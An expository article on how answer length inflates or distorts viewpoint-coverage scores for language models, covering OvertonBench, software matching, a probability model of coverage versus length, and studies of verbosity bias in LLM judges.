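# How answer length distorts viewpoint-coverage scores for language models

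## What a viewpoint-coverage score measures

People ask language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, many questions that have no settled answer, such as whether the state should execute murderers or whether God exists. A viewpoint-coverage score is the share of reasonable positions on such a question that a model represents in a single answer, from 0 for none to 1 for all. To calculate it, researchers list the positions and check the answer against each one. They use the scores to compare models and, in some projects, to train them.

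Differences in answer length make viewpoint-coverage scores harder to interpret than they seem. A 600-word answer has room for more positions than a 150-word one, and some scoring methods may also reward length itself, so a model can score higher by writing more. Whether this is a flaw in the measurement depends on what the extra words contain and on how the researchers decide that an answer represents a position.

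### Overton pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguished three ways for a model to be pluralistic. A steerable model faithfully adopts a given perspective when a user asks for it. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as a given population would. An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, and this is the kind of pluralism that coverage scores measure. It is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.

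They define a reasonable answer as one that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or that significant parts of the population would agree with. An answer that anyone can verify conclusively, or that nearly everybody accepts, is classed as correct instead. The Overton window of a question is the set of all its reasonable answers, and a single response is Overton-pluralistic if it includes all of them.

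The test applies to a single answer because a reader usually gets only one. Suppose opinion in a country splits 60 to 40 on a contested question, and a model answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. Over many samples the model matches the population, but each reader sees only one side. The model therefore satisfies distributional pluralism but completely fails Overton pluralism.

This choice ties the measure to length. Sorensen and colleagues list the need for long-form responses containing several answers as a limitation of their framework. A one-word reply cannot be Overton-pluralistic on any question with two reasonable answers, so some of the link between length and score follows from the definition. A correction for length should therefore not aim to remove all of it.

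### The formula, and who decides

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the definition into a number. Write W(x) for the Overton window of a question x, and M(x) for the answer of model M. Coverage is the share of positions in the window that the answer represents:

$$\text{Coverage}(M,x)=\frac{\text{number of positions in } W(x) \text{ that } M(x) \text{ represents}}{\text{number of positions in } W(x)}$$

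A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage across all questions in the OvertonBench benchmark, with each question weighted equally. Covering one more reference position (a viewpoint the researchers check an answer against) therefore raises the score more when a question has fewer of them. A question on diversity programs has 4 reference positions, so covering one more adds 0.25 to coverage for that question. A question on firing government workers has 19, so covering one more adds about 0.05.

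The formula does not define when an answer represents a position. Poole-Dayan and colleagues let the people who hold the position decide. Under their formal definition, an answer covers a position if a majority of its holders feel represented. In practice, they require the holders' average rating to reach 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, which can give a different result. For example, if five people share a view and rate an answer 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, most of them feel fully represented, but the average is 3.4, so the position does not count as covered.

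### How OvertonBench finds the positions

The team recruited 1,208 English-speaking people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid studies, and balanced the sample by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. They chose 60 questions: 15 political ones from a dataset on perceived political slant, and 45 on values and daily life ("Is piracy theft?") from PRISM, a collection of prompts written by people around the world. Each participant received three questions, so each question had about 60 participants.

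For each question, a participant first wrote a short statement of their own view. The participant then read answers from eight models, in random order, and rated how far each one represented that view. Finally, the participant voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants. Participants gave 28,992 ratings in all.

The votes define the positions. An algorithm adapted from Polis, a system for mapping opinion in online deliberation, groups people who agreed and disagreed with the same statements. It starts from an upper limit on the number of groups, splits off people who lie far from every group's center, and merges groups that are nearly alike. The team ran it under many settings and kept, for each question, the grouping with the cleanest separation. Nobody had to write down a list of positions in advance, which is the main attraction of the method. (It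 is not quite free of machine influence: for the 45 PRISM questions, a language model wrote the statements that the earliest participants voted on.)

The groups appear to be real, though they overlap. Members approved of 85% of the statements by others in their own group and 49% of the statements by outsiders. The average silhouette score, a measure of separation with a maximum of 1, was 0.38, which the team interprets as moderate separation with some overlap. The boundaries between positions therefore depend partly on the settings used to group people.

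The threshold of 4 is also a choice. With thresholds from 3.6 to 3.9, the top three models stayed the same, but the typical rank correlation with the original order was only 0.64. Eight models form 28 pairs, and a correlation of 0.64 means that about five of those pairs swap order.

### A worked example: gun control

One question was whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. The votes produced six positions. In an example from Poole-Dayan and colleagues, an answer represents two of them, so its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. About 61% of participants held the first position, that stricter laws would reduce violence. About 5% held the second, a mixed view that accepts some regulation but affirms the right to bear arms.

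They also report a weighted version, which counts each position by the share of people who hold it. In this example, the weighted score is 0.61 + 0.05, or about 0.66. Weighting suits questions with many rare views, where leaving out a position that almost nobody holds should lower the score only slightly. The example is a real answer from OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted. The other seven models scored 0 on both.

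The unweighted score can also be much higher than the weighted one. On a question about Russia as an ally, three of the models covered four of eight positions, for a coverage of 0.50 but a weighted coverage of 0.07. With about 60 people per question, 7% is about four people, so each of the four positions was held by one person, and the group's "average rating" was that person's rating. The unweighted score counts such a group as much as one that contains most of the sample. A model can therefore raise its score a lot by covering a few rare views, and some of that gain will be noise.

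### Matching positions by software

Studies with a thousand paid participants are slow and expensive. Most other researchers use software to check the text for each position on a ready-made list. This method doesn't need ratings from the people who hold those views.

One tool for this is natural language inference (NLI), in which a model takes two pieces of text and decides whether the first implies the second. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a system that combines several language models, and tests it on Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that pairs situations with the values at stake in them. An NLI model checks the answer against each listed value, and a value counts as covered if any sentence in the answer implies it. The score is the percentage of listed values covered. *VITAL* (2025) applies the same kind of test to questions about health. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through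 In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) instead draws its positions from about 1,200 Reddit threads. It breaks the comments into single claims, clusters the claims, and checks which clusters a model's answer expresses.

The other common tool is sentence similarity. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) train a small model to turn each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. They mask words that come from the question and compare every perspective in the answer with every reference position. They pair a perspective with a reference only if each is the other's best match, and then remove both from the pool. They use these steps because linking each perspective to its nearest reference above a similarity threshold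 produced bad matches. Sentences about the same question share so much vocabulary that several perspectives ended up linked to one reference, and a single sentence could resemble several references while expressing only one. Coverage is the share of references that are paired at the end.

*DOCKET* (2026) is a benchmark built on public comments about proposed US regulations. For each claim in a model's comment, similarity search finds the three nearest claims by real commenters, and a language model then judges each pair. The benchmark reports both recall and precision. Recall is the same as coverage, the share of the human material that the model's comment includes. Precision, also called validity in work on pluralism, is the share of the model's own material that matches something a person wrote.

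Both families of methods report a share between 0 and 1, but the shares are not interchangeable. Software checks whether a position appears anywhere in the text, while OvertonBench counts it only if people who hold it feel mostly represented after reading the whole answer. The gun-control question shows how much the results may differ. The question names two positions, and it would be odd if seven models had answered it without mentioning either. A matching program would probably have given them some credit, but the participants gave them none.

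Software matching also makes errors that may depend on length. Poole-Dayan's team first tried NLI, then abandoned it. In an appendix, Poole-Dayan writes that it "broke down on longer texts" and could not handle sentences that make several claims. This is a recollection, not a published comparison, but if it holds in general, the measurement becomes less reliable as answers get longer. The rule that one matching sentence is enough creates the opposite risk, since each added sentence is another chance for a false match. During peer review of the paper by Mundada and colleagues, an area chair asked for evidence on such false positives and negatives. The team replied that it had since run a human check and that its findings stood.

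Answer length can also affect human ratings. A participant may see a long, careful answer as a sign of respect for all sides and rate it generously, or may rate it lower because their own view gets one sentence out of forty and feels like an afterthought. Poole-Dayan and colleagues name verbosity and hedging as influences on perceived representation that they hope to study in future work, so the direction of the effect of length in their data is not yet known.

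### How length gets into the score

A length confound is a difference in score that comes from answer length and that readers take for a difference in pluralism. A causal diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, helps to separate the ways in which this can happen:

```
Model's range of views   →  Viewpoints in the answer  →  Score
Length                   →  Viewpoints in the answer  →  Score
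Length                   →  Padding  →  Judge's leniency  →  Score
Prompt or house style    →  Length
Prompt or house style    →  Viewpoints in the answer
```

Suppose a question has six reference positions and a 150-word answer states three of them, so its coverage is 0.5. If the answer grows to 300 words and the added text states a fourth position, coverage rises to 0.67. The score should rise, because the longer answer gives the reader a view that the short one left out. A length correction that removed this gain would remove part of what the score is meant to measure.

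Suppose instead that the new words are padding that repeats the same three positions with more caveats and a longer conclusion. True coverage is still 0.5. But a judge with a verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers even when the added words bring no relevant content, may credit a fourth position and also arrive at 0.67. This gain is an error, and a good evaluation should remove it. But the two 300-word answers now have the same length and the same score, so an evaluator can tell them apart only by reading the added words.

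Longer answers can also add viewpoints that match no reference position. The coverage formula doesn't penalize these, because its denominator counts only the reference positions. A model that gives twenty views, four of which match different reference positions, gets the same coverage as one that gives only those four. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, note that a system can therefore look more pluralistic just by generating more views, even unsupported ones, and they recommend reporting validity alongside coverage.

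The prompt and the house style (the habits of format and length that a company trains into its model) come earlier in the diagram because each can change both the length of an answer and the viewpoints in it. An evaluator who tells one model to cover all sides and gives another only the question is comparing prompts as much as models, so both models should get the same instructions. *Modular Pluralism* reports that instructions to reflect diverse values did not consistently increase coverage and often produced a stiff "on one hand, on the other" template.

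Whether to remove the influence of a model's house style depends on the purpose of the comparison. If someone is choosing a chatbot for a school and a model scores low because it habitually answers in two short paragraphs, the low score is fair, because students will see fewer views. But a researcher who wants to know whether one model can draw on a wider range of positions than another needs to let both answer at the same length.

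## Why longer answers cover more reference positions

A model's coverage tends to rise when it writes more, even if its range of views stays the same. Each added statement is another chance to mention a position the answer has not yet covered, and the coverage formula does not penalize statements that match no position. When software does the matching, each added statement is also another chance for a false match. Both effects follow from basic probability, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how large they can get.

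### More statements, more chances

Treat an answer as a series of *n* statements, each a sentence or clause that puts forward one view. Suppose each statement expresses reference position *k* with probability $p_k$, regardless of what the other statements contain. One statement then omits position *k* with probability $1-p_k$, and all *n* statements omit it with probability $(1-p_k)^n$. In the remaining cases the answer includes the position at least once. Averaging over the *K* reference positions gives the expected coverage:

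$$E[\text{Coverage}]=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[1-(1-p_k)^n\right]$$

Adding one statement to an answer of $n$ statements raises expected coverage by the average of $p_k(1-p_k)^n$ over the positions $k$. This gain is never negative, so a longer answer never has lower expected coverage. The gain shrinks as $n$ grows, because a new statement is more likely to repeat a position the answer already contains.

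The table uses an invented question with six reference positions. For each position, it gives the probability that a single statement expresses that position and the probability that an answer of 4, 8 or 16 statements includes it. At 25 words per statement, these answers would be 100, 200 and 400 words long.

| Probability per statement | 4 statements | 8 statements | 16 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
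| 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| **Expected coverage** | **0.48** | **0.69** | **0.85** |

The model draws on the same views in the same proportions at every length, yet its expected coverage is 0.37 higher at 16 statements than at 4. The first statement adds 0.17, the fifth adds 0.07 and the seventeenth would add only 0.01. Someone who reads the longer answer does see more views, but the higher coverage doesn't mean that the model has a broader range.

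That mistake can reverse a ranking. For example, a second model that expressed all six positions equally often would be more balanced than the first, but its expected coverage with 4 statements would be 0.52. The first model, with 8 statements, would score 0.69 and appear more pluralistic. If both wrote 8 statements, the balanced model would score 0.77 and the first model 0.69.

Longer answers gain coverage mostly from rare positions. In the table, the three most common positions account for about 70% of the coverage at 4 statements, but the three rarest account for about 70% of the gain between 8 and 16 statements. Weighting positions by the number of people who hold them reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. If the population shares equaled the probabilities in the table, weighted coverage would still rise from 0.60 to 0.81 and then 0.93.

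Questions with more reference positions also take longer answers to cover. If each statement is equally likely to express any of the $K$ positions, a model needs an average of $K(1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{K})$ statements to mention them all, a standard result for the coupon collector's problem. This is about 8 statements for the OvertonBench question on diversity programs, which has 4 positions, and about 67 for the question on firing government workers, which has 19. A 200-word answer could reasonably cover all 4 positions but has no realistic chance of covering all 19.

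Test scores were also lower on questions with more reference perspectives. Fu and colleagues sorted their test questions by the number of reference perspectives and prompted OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to approach each topic from many angles. Its average score, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match, was 44.8 on questions with five references and 34.6 on questions with ten. The two groups contained different questions, so the longer list may not explain all of the drop.

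All of this applies to methods that credit a position if it appears anywhere in the text. OvertonBench's human ratings may not follow the same pattern, because participants judge the answer as a whole.

### False matches add up

Suppose that matching software checks every statement in an answer against every reference position and credits a position after a single match. If each statement has a 2% chance of wrongly matching a position that the answer never expresses, the chance of at least one false match over *n* statements is $1-0.98^n$. The software will credit the absent position 8% of the time in an answer with 4 statements, 15% with 8 and 28% with 16.

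False matches inflate the score more when more positions are absent from the answer. In the six-position example, they raise expected coverage at 16 statements only from 0.85 to 0.89, because few positions remain for the software to credit by mistake. If an answer instead states three of the six positions and fills the rest of its 16 statements with repetition, its true coverage is 0.50, but false matches raise the expected score to 0.64. The error therefore inflates the scores of narrow, padded answers most, and many such errors would make models look more alike than they are.

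Repetition can also raise the score for a position the answer already contains. If the software detects a stated position only 80% of the time, stating it twice in different words raises the chance of detection to 96%, provided the two attempts are independent. The score can therefore go up even though the answer contains no new position. An evaluator who checks only for false matches will miss this effect.

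The 2% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that errors on different statements are independent, which they probably aren't. If a misleading phrase causes the software to match one sentence wrongly, it will tend to make the same mistake on other sentences that share the phrase. When this happens, false matches accumulate more slowly than the formula predicts.

### What one-to-one matching can and cannot fix

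Fu and colleagues' one-to-one matching is a partial fix. Under this rule, an answer with four statements can earn credit for at most four positions, however vague the statements are. The algorithm also rejects any pair with a similarity below 0.70.

The matcher was tested on hand-written paraphrases of reference perspectives, each of which it had to link to its source. A question counted as correct only if every link was right. An ordinary sentence-similarity model that linked each paraphrase to its nearest reference got 72.8% of the questions right. Requiring one-to-one matches raised this to 90.9%, and further training of the similarity model raised it to 94.4%.

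Most of the improvement came on short lists of perspectives. Where the answer had no more perspectives than the reference list, one-to-one matching raised accuracy from 68.0% to 95.5%. Where it had at least as many, as long answers tend to, accuracy rose only from 80.8% to 83.3%, and to 86.7% after the extra training. Small language models prompted to do the matching had much more trouble with the second case. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 92.0% in the first case to 10.8% in the second.

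Surplus perspectives don't explain all of this. The trained matcher scored 87.5% with three perspectives and three references, where there was no surplus, and 90.0% with five perspectives and three references, so something else about the second test must have made it harder. The test also used paraphrases that were each written to express a single view, which are easier to match than sentences from ordinary chatbot prose.

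Even a perfect one-to-one rule allows false matches, because a statement's single match can be to the wrong position. The procedure can also match a repeated view to a position the answer never stated. Suppose an answer states twice that stricter gun laws reduce violence. The first statement has a similarity of 0.92 to the correct reference position and is matched to it. The second has a similarity of 0.88 to the same position, which is no longer available, and 0.74 to a different one about keeping guns away from criminals. Since 0.74 is above the threshold, the algorithm accepts the second match, and the answer gets credit for both positions despite stating only one. (These similarities are invented, but the steps are those of the published algorithm.) Longer answers with more repetition have more leftover statements that can be falsely matched in this way.

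### Real answers are not independent draws

The formula treats the views in an answer as draws from a bag, with each view put back before the next draw. People and language models don't write this way, and the differences can make coverage grow faster or slower than the formula predicts.

Coverage rises more slowly with length when an answer repeats itself. If half of the statements in a 16-statement answer restate the other half, the answer makes only eight distinct statements, and expected coverage in the six-position example falls from 0.85 to 0.69. Fu and colleagues trained the same model with and without a reward for distinct perspectives. Without the reward, its answers kept getting longer during training, while with it their length leveled off. The model trained without the reward wrote longer answers but had no higher coverage, scoring 53.9 on questions with five references, against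 54.6 for the model trained with it.

Coverage also grows more slowly with length when an answer takes a side. A model that opens by arguing for stricter gun control will probably use its next ten sentences to support that argument. Each sentence makes the next one more likely to express the same position, so a long one-sided essay may cover no more positions than its first paragraph does.

By contrast, a model that plans to list different views will avoid those it has already mentioned. In the best case, every statement adds a new reference position, so four statements cover 0.67 of the six positions instead of 0.48, and six statements cover them all. After that, more length can't increase true coverage, and any further rise in the score comes from matching errors.

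Fu and colleagues published a sample answer from their trained model that contains both planning and repetition. The topic was playing video games when there is no work to do. The model first listed ten perspectives, one per sentence, including happiness, productivity, autonomy and a duty to contribute to society. It then repeated all ten in a summary. Each question in this set has five reference perspectives, so under one-to-one matching at least five of the model's ten could not match anything, but this did not reduce its coverage.

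A model may also never express some positions, which limits its coverage at any answer length. If it never expresses two of six, $p_k$ is zero for both and its true coverage can't exceed 0.67. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) gives some indication that this happens. It measures the share of topic clusters in human book reviews that appear at least once in a set of generated reviews. With prompts that assigned the model different personas, Google's Gemini-2.5 reached 98.0%. OpenAI's GPT-4, an older model, peaked at 62.7%, below the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. For every model, coverage of whole perspectives was considerably lower than coverage of topics.

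If more than a third of the topics are missing from an entire set of reviews, a few extra paragraphs in one answer are unlikely to supply them, although a finite set can't prove that a missing topic has a probability of exactly zero. Personas also consistently did better than raising the randomness of the output. This fits the formula, because a persona changes the probabilities $p_k$, while extra length only gives the model more draws at the same probabilities.

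### Longer answers after alignment

The best-documented case of language models moving toward longer answers with more views in each is now historical. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) studied the effects of alignment, the step in which a developer turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant. Earlier research had found that alignment makes a model's answers less diverse, so that asking the same question several times produces nearly the same reply. They asked whether the missing views had disappeared or had moved into a single answer.

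They compared three versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters: the base model, the base model with three sample exchanges in its prompt, and Llama 2 Chat, the aligned version. They used 434 short questions on controversial topics from the ConflictingQA dataset and a set they call LIMA-OE, which has 50 open-ended questions, mostly of the kind people post on advice forums. Each version answered every question five times. To measure how similar the five answers were, they reduced words to their stems and calculated the share of stems that two answers had in common, from 0 to 1.

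| Version of Llama 2 | ConflictingQA: average length | ConflictingQA: similarity | LIMA-OE: average length | LIMA-OE: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 37 | 0.17 | 149 | 0.11 |
| Base with sample exchanges | 203 | 0.23 | 261 | 0.24 |
| Chat | 412 | 0.36 | 552 | 0.34 |

Alignment made answers about 11 times longer on the controversial questions and almost 4 times longer on the open-ended ones, while repeated answers became more alike. The paper's table gives no unit for length.

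Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the answers to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most base-model answers took one side. The aligned model answered "both" much more often, and more consistently from one sample to the next. On a yes-or-no question, an answer that presents both sides covers two positions instead of one. By this direct but very coarse measure, coverage rose as answers got longer.

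They also checked whether alignment had removed anything useful. GPT-4 rated how fully a Chat answer contained the information in each of five base-model answers to the same question, and separately rated how helpful each base-model answer was. When the Chat answer left something out, the base-model answer tended to be unhelpful. The team concluded that one aligned answer combines the useful content of several base-model samples and leaves out the rest. The large difference in length makes this finding less surprising, since an answer several times longer than another has plenty of room for the other's content.

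A further experiment helps show whether alignment had given the model new views to express. The team put sample answers from Llama 2 Chat into the base model's prompt, along with a short summary of what the answer should contain, and took the attempt closest to Chat's answers out of five. On the open-ended questions, these attempts resembled Chat's answers almost as much as Chat's answers resembled each other (0.33 against 0.34). On the controversial questions the gap was larger (0.31 against 0.36). The base model could therefore already produce much of what the aligned model wrote. This resembles the six-position example, where the range of views stays the same and each answer contains more of it. The comparison isn't exact, because the summaries gave the base model hints about content and alignment also changed which statements the model was likely to make.

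None of these comparisons holds length fixed, so they can't show how many two-sided answers would remain if Llama 2 Chat had to be as brief as the base model. Alignment also doesn't always produce long answers. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was also aligned, but its answers to the controversial questions had an average length of only 98, less than a quarter of Chat's. Its five answers were the most alike, with a similarity of 0.45, so greater length can't be the only reason that aligned models repeat themselves across samples. In a workshop version of the paper, Lake and colleagues called for separate measures of diversity in wording and in meaning.

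The models in the study are several generations old and, apart from GPT-3.5 Turbo, had at most about 7 billion parameters. The study explains how chatbots came to write long answers that include several views, but it doesn't show how much coverage a current model gains from another hundred words.

### Measurements from 2026

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 turned up no study that measures viewpoint coverage against answer length, though one may exist. The field is small. Wu and Bodhwani surveyed pluralism research and found 29 studies that met their criteria for a clear goal and a clear human reference group, and only four dealt with Overton pluralism. The nearest measurements come from benchmarks in medicine and planning, where graders check an answer against a list of required points. This is much like scoring coverage, but the points are facts and recommendations instead of opinions.

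In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, for concise, default or detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios in Chinese. From concise to detailed, the median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters for DeepSeek and from about 820 to 2,500 for Qwen. Scores rose with length in both models, by an average of 0.058 per 1,000 characters. That is a gain of roughly 0.08 to 0.10 between concise and detailed answers, with a maximum score of 1.

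The gain is notable because this benchmark, unlike a coverage score, can penalize a bad addition. An answer with a safety-critical error earns no points for that scenario. But as Zhao and colleagues point out, a request for detail changes what a model writes about as well as how much it writes, so the slope combines both effects. A single slope also can't show whether the gains shrink at greater lengths, as the formula predicts.

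*MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, also ran models without its usual 3,000-word limit on briefs. GPT-6 Astra wrote about three times as much, and its score rose from 0.485 to 0.562, a gain with a 95% interval of 0.024 to 0.125. GPT-5.4 rose from 0.370 to 0.493. Both models evidently left relevant points out of their shorter briefs.

Astra's gain is much smaller than independent draws would suggest. In the six-position example, an answer with 4 statements starts at 0.48, almost the same score as Astra's, and tripling its length raises expected coverage to 0.79. Astra reached only 0.56. It may have repeated itself, or used the 3,000 words for its most important points and kept the weaker ones for later. It may also have had almost no chance of producing some of the required points at any length. The published scores don't distinguish between these explanations, and the example's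 invented probabilities weren't meant to fit planning briefs. Still, the comparison is a reason not to use the simple formula to predict how much a real model will gain.

Across all models, average length and score had a rank correlation of 0.70 without the limit and 0.26 with it, where 1 would mean that models with longer answers always scored higher. Part of the 0.70 correlation could arise because stronger models tend to write more. The models ranked almost the same with and without the limit, with a rank correlation of 0.95 between the two sets of scores. Some long answers also scored poorly. Under the limit, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the longest briefs, at about 5,200 words before the benchmark cut them off, and scored 0.371, while Qwen3.8-Max never reached 3,000 words and scored 0.410.

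## What judges are asked, and when they favor longer answers

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares answers. How much answer length can affect its scores depends on what researchers ask it to decide. Work on pluralism uses three questions that sound alike but leave very different room for length:

| Question | What it tests | Effect of a longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer contain this view? | Containment | Raises the score or leaves it unchanged, apart from judging errors |
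| Would someone who holds this view feel represented? | Felt representation | Can raise or lower the score |
| Which of two answers is more pluralistic? | Comparison | Depends on what the judge takes "pluralistic" to mean |

### Containment, representation and comparison

Length helps most when the judge checks whether an answer contains a given view, because adding text can't remove credit for a view already stated. The main risk of writing more is that the judge overlooks a view in the middle of a long text.

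OvertonBench, by contrast, measured felt representation by asking, "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?" This question concerns the whole answer, so adding new views can dilute the ones already there.

Suppose a short answer states three of six positions, and the people who hold those three give it average ratings of 4.3, 4.1 and 4.0. Its coverage is 0.50. A longer version states all six positions, but each gets a smaller share of the text. The original groups' averages fall to 4.1, 3.9 and 3.8, and the three new groups' averages are 4.0, 3.9 and 3.7. A containment judge would raise the score to 1.00, but coverage measured by felt representation would fall to 0.33, because only two of the six groups reach the threshold of 4.

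These ratings are invented, and a longer answer could just as well be rated higher. A gun owner may give a low rating to an answer that only notes that some people value the Second Amendment, and a higher one to an answer that adds a paragraph on self-defense. A containment judge would count that paragraph as padding if it introduces no new viewpoint, even though it may be the reason the gun owner finds the answer fair.

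Poole-Dayan and colleagues calculated a combined score for all eight models, counting a position as covered if its holders gave at least one of the eight answers an average rating of 4 or more. The combined score was 0.687, compared with an average of 0.39 for a single model. The two questions could produce different scores for one long answer made by joining all eight. A containment judge might well give it 0.687, but no participant rated such an answer, and someone who felt represented by one of the eight might feel less so after reading the other seven.

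Human raters were also hard to satisfy on popular views. A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have a weighted score of 0.524, but seven of the eight models scored lower. The models seem unlikely to have omitted the most common opinion that often. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings within large groups may be noisier, because people who share a view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it.

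Comparing two responses leaves the most to the judge. According to Poole-Dayan and colleagues, the evaluations in *Modular Pluralism* and *VITAL* had human annotators or GPT-4 choose the more pluralistic of two responses, in addition to checking for listed values. Judges can make this choice without a list of positions, so they have to decide how much the number of views, the space for each and the tone should count. If two answers contain the same four views and one is twice as long, the longer one may look more thorough. The result is also only relative, so an answer with two views can beat an answer with one on a question that has ten.

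People who compare answers may penalize breadth. In the Model Slant dataset, the source of OvertonBench's 15 political questions, people compared pairs of answers for political slant. Across the seven models that both projects tested, people tended to see those with higher OvertonScores as more slanted. The correlation between neutrality and OvertonScore was −0.41, which could easily arise by chance with seven models. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest OvertonScore on the political questions but ranked as the second most slanted model in the Model Slant study. Slant is also different from a lack of pluralism. Still, comparisons and coverage scores may not rank models in the same order.

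### Verbosity bias

Verbosity bias is a preference for extra words that add no relevant content, so a judge that favors a longer answer because it states an extra view is not showing this bias. To demonstrate the bias, researchers have to separate the effect of length from the effect of added content, and much of the research on verbosity bias has been about how to do this.

Saito and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than people did. Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split a model's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins, into two components. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency, while information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which grows with length. They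 concluded that length affects win rates through information mass, and proposed comparing answers with reference answers of similar length.

The split is useful for judging general quality but awkward for measuring coverage, because viewpoints are part of an answer's information. An evaluator who removed the whole effect of information mass would also remove much of what a coverage score is supposed to detect. A coverage score should separate information that states a new view from information that only elaborates on an old one.

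Both studies used judges that are now several generations old, and there is some more recent evidence that a judge can prefer shorter answers. Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate answers for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. Their trained version of Qwen3-8B averaged 4.73, while the untrained version, explicitly prompted to cover many perspectives, averaged 4.37. The models that were only prompted tended to write substantially longer answers than the trained ones, so length alone can't have decided these ratings. But the answers differed in many other ways, and a mild preference for length could still have narrowed the gap.

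### Two measurements from 2026

Two studies published in 2026 measured verbosity bias directly and got results that are hard to reconcile. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 questions on mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and instruction following. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer and an expansion intended to add detail but no new facts. The base answers averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. Five judges then picked the better answer in each pair or declared a tie, which was the correct verdict because the content was meant to be equivalent.

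The bias score in this study is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A score of 0 means no net preference, and a score of 1 means the judge always chose the longer answer.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's. They used MT-Bench, which has 2,391 comparisons of two chatbot answers, with verdicts from human experts. Each judge saw each pair in both orders. They measured verbosity bias as the correlation between the difference in the answers' lengths and the judge's verdict.

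The table gives results for the five judges that appear in both studies. The first three columns of numbers are bias scores from the 50 expansion pairs, each under a different prompt, and the last is the correlation on MT-Bench.

| Judge | Bias score, minimal prompt | Bias score, step-by-step reasoning | Bias score, reasoning plus rubric | Correlation on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 0.0011 |
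| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 0.0035 |

With the minimal prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models clearly favored longer answers. Llama's score means it chose the longer answer in 22 more pairs than the shorter one. Claude chose the shorter answer in six more pairs than the longer one, and GPT-4o did so in two more, so neither score is strong evidence of a preference for shorter answers.

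The prompt mattered about as much as the judge. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o went from near neutral to +0.26 and Claude's preference for shorter answers disappeared. For the third prompt, Soumik added a rubric that scored accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, and ran each comparison in both orders. Scoring completeness and depth could lead a judge to reward length, but the rubric can't explain the whole effect, because most of GPT-4o's shift came from the reasoning step alone.

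The third prompt also raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%. Someone choosing the prompt with the highest human agreement would therefore have picked the one that gave Claude its strongest preference for longer answers. A judge can agree closely with human raters and still have verbosity bias, and the raters may share some of that bias.

Soumik also checked whether the judges could recognize a real loss of content. He took 25 comprehensive answers, averaging 485 words, and cut each to about 40% of its length. With the minimal prompt, the judges preferred the complete answer in 22 to 25 of the 25 pairs, but a judge that always chose the longer answer would also pass this test.

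The expansion pairs have weaknesses too. In 16 of the 50, the intended expansion came out shorter than the base answer. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so the longer answer in them was not the padded one. A single model wrote all the filler, and other models or people may pad differently. The paper also contains a claim that all five judges preferred concise answers, which its results contradict. The claim is left over from an earlier analysis that confused an answer's position on the page with its length.

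Norman and colleagues found almost no verbosity bias, with all 21 correlations below 0.011, including those for newer judges such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They take this as a sign that the bias is now much less of a practical concern, but they caution that they used one prompt and one measure and don't claim to have shown that the problem is solved.

The values are too small to rank the judges. If the calculation used all 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically move a correlation by about 0.02 in either direction, which is more than the spread between the 21 judges. The table therefore doesn't show that Claude Sonnet 4 is more prone to verbosity bias than Llama.

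The different units don't explain the gap between the studies. Suppose a judge chose the longer answer in 70% of all MT-Bench pairs and the shorter one in 30%, giving a bias score of +0.40. If differences in length followed a bell curve, the correlation would be about 0.32, about 30 times the largest value that Norman and colleagues report.

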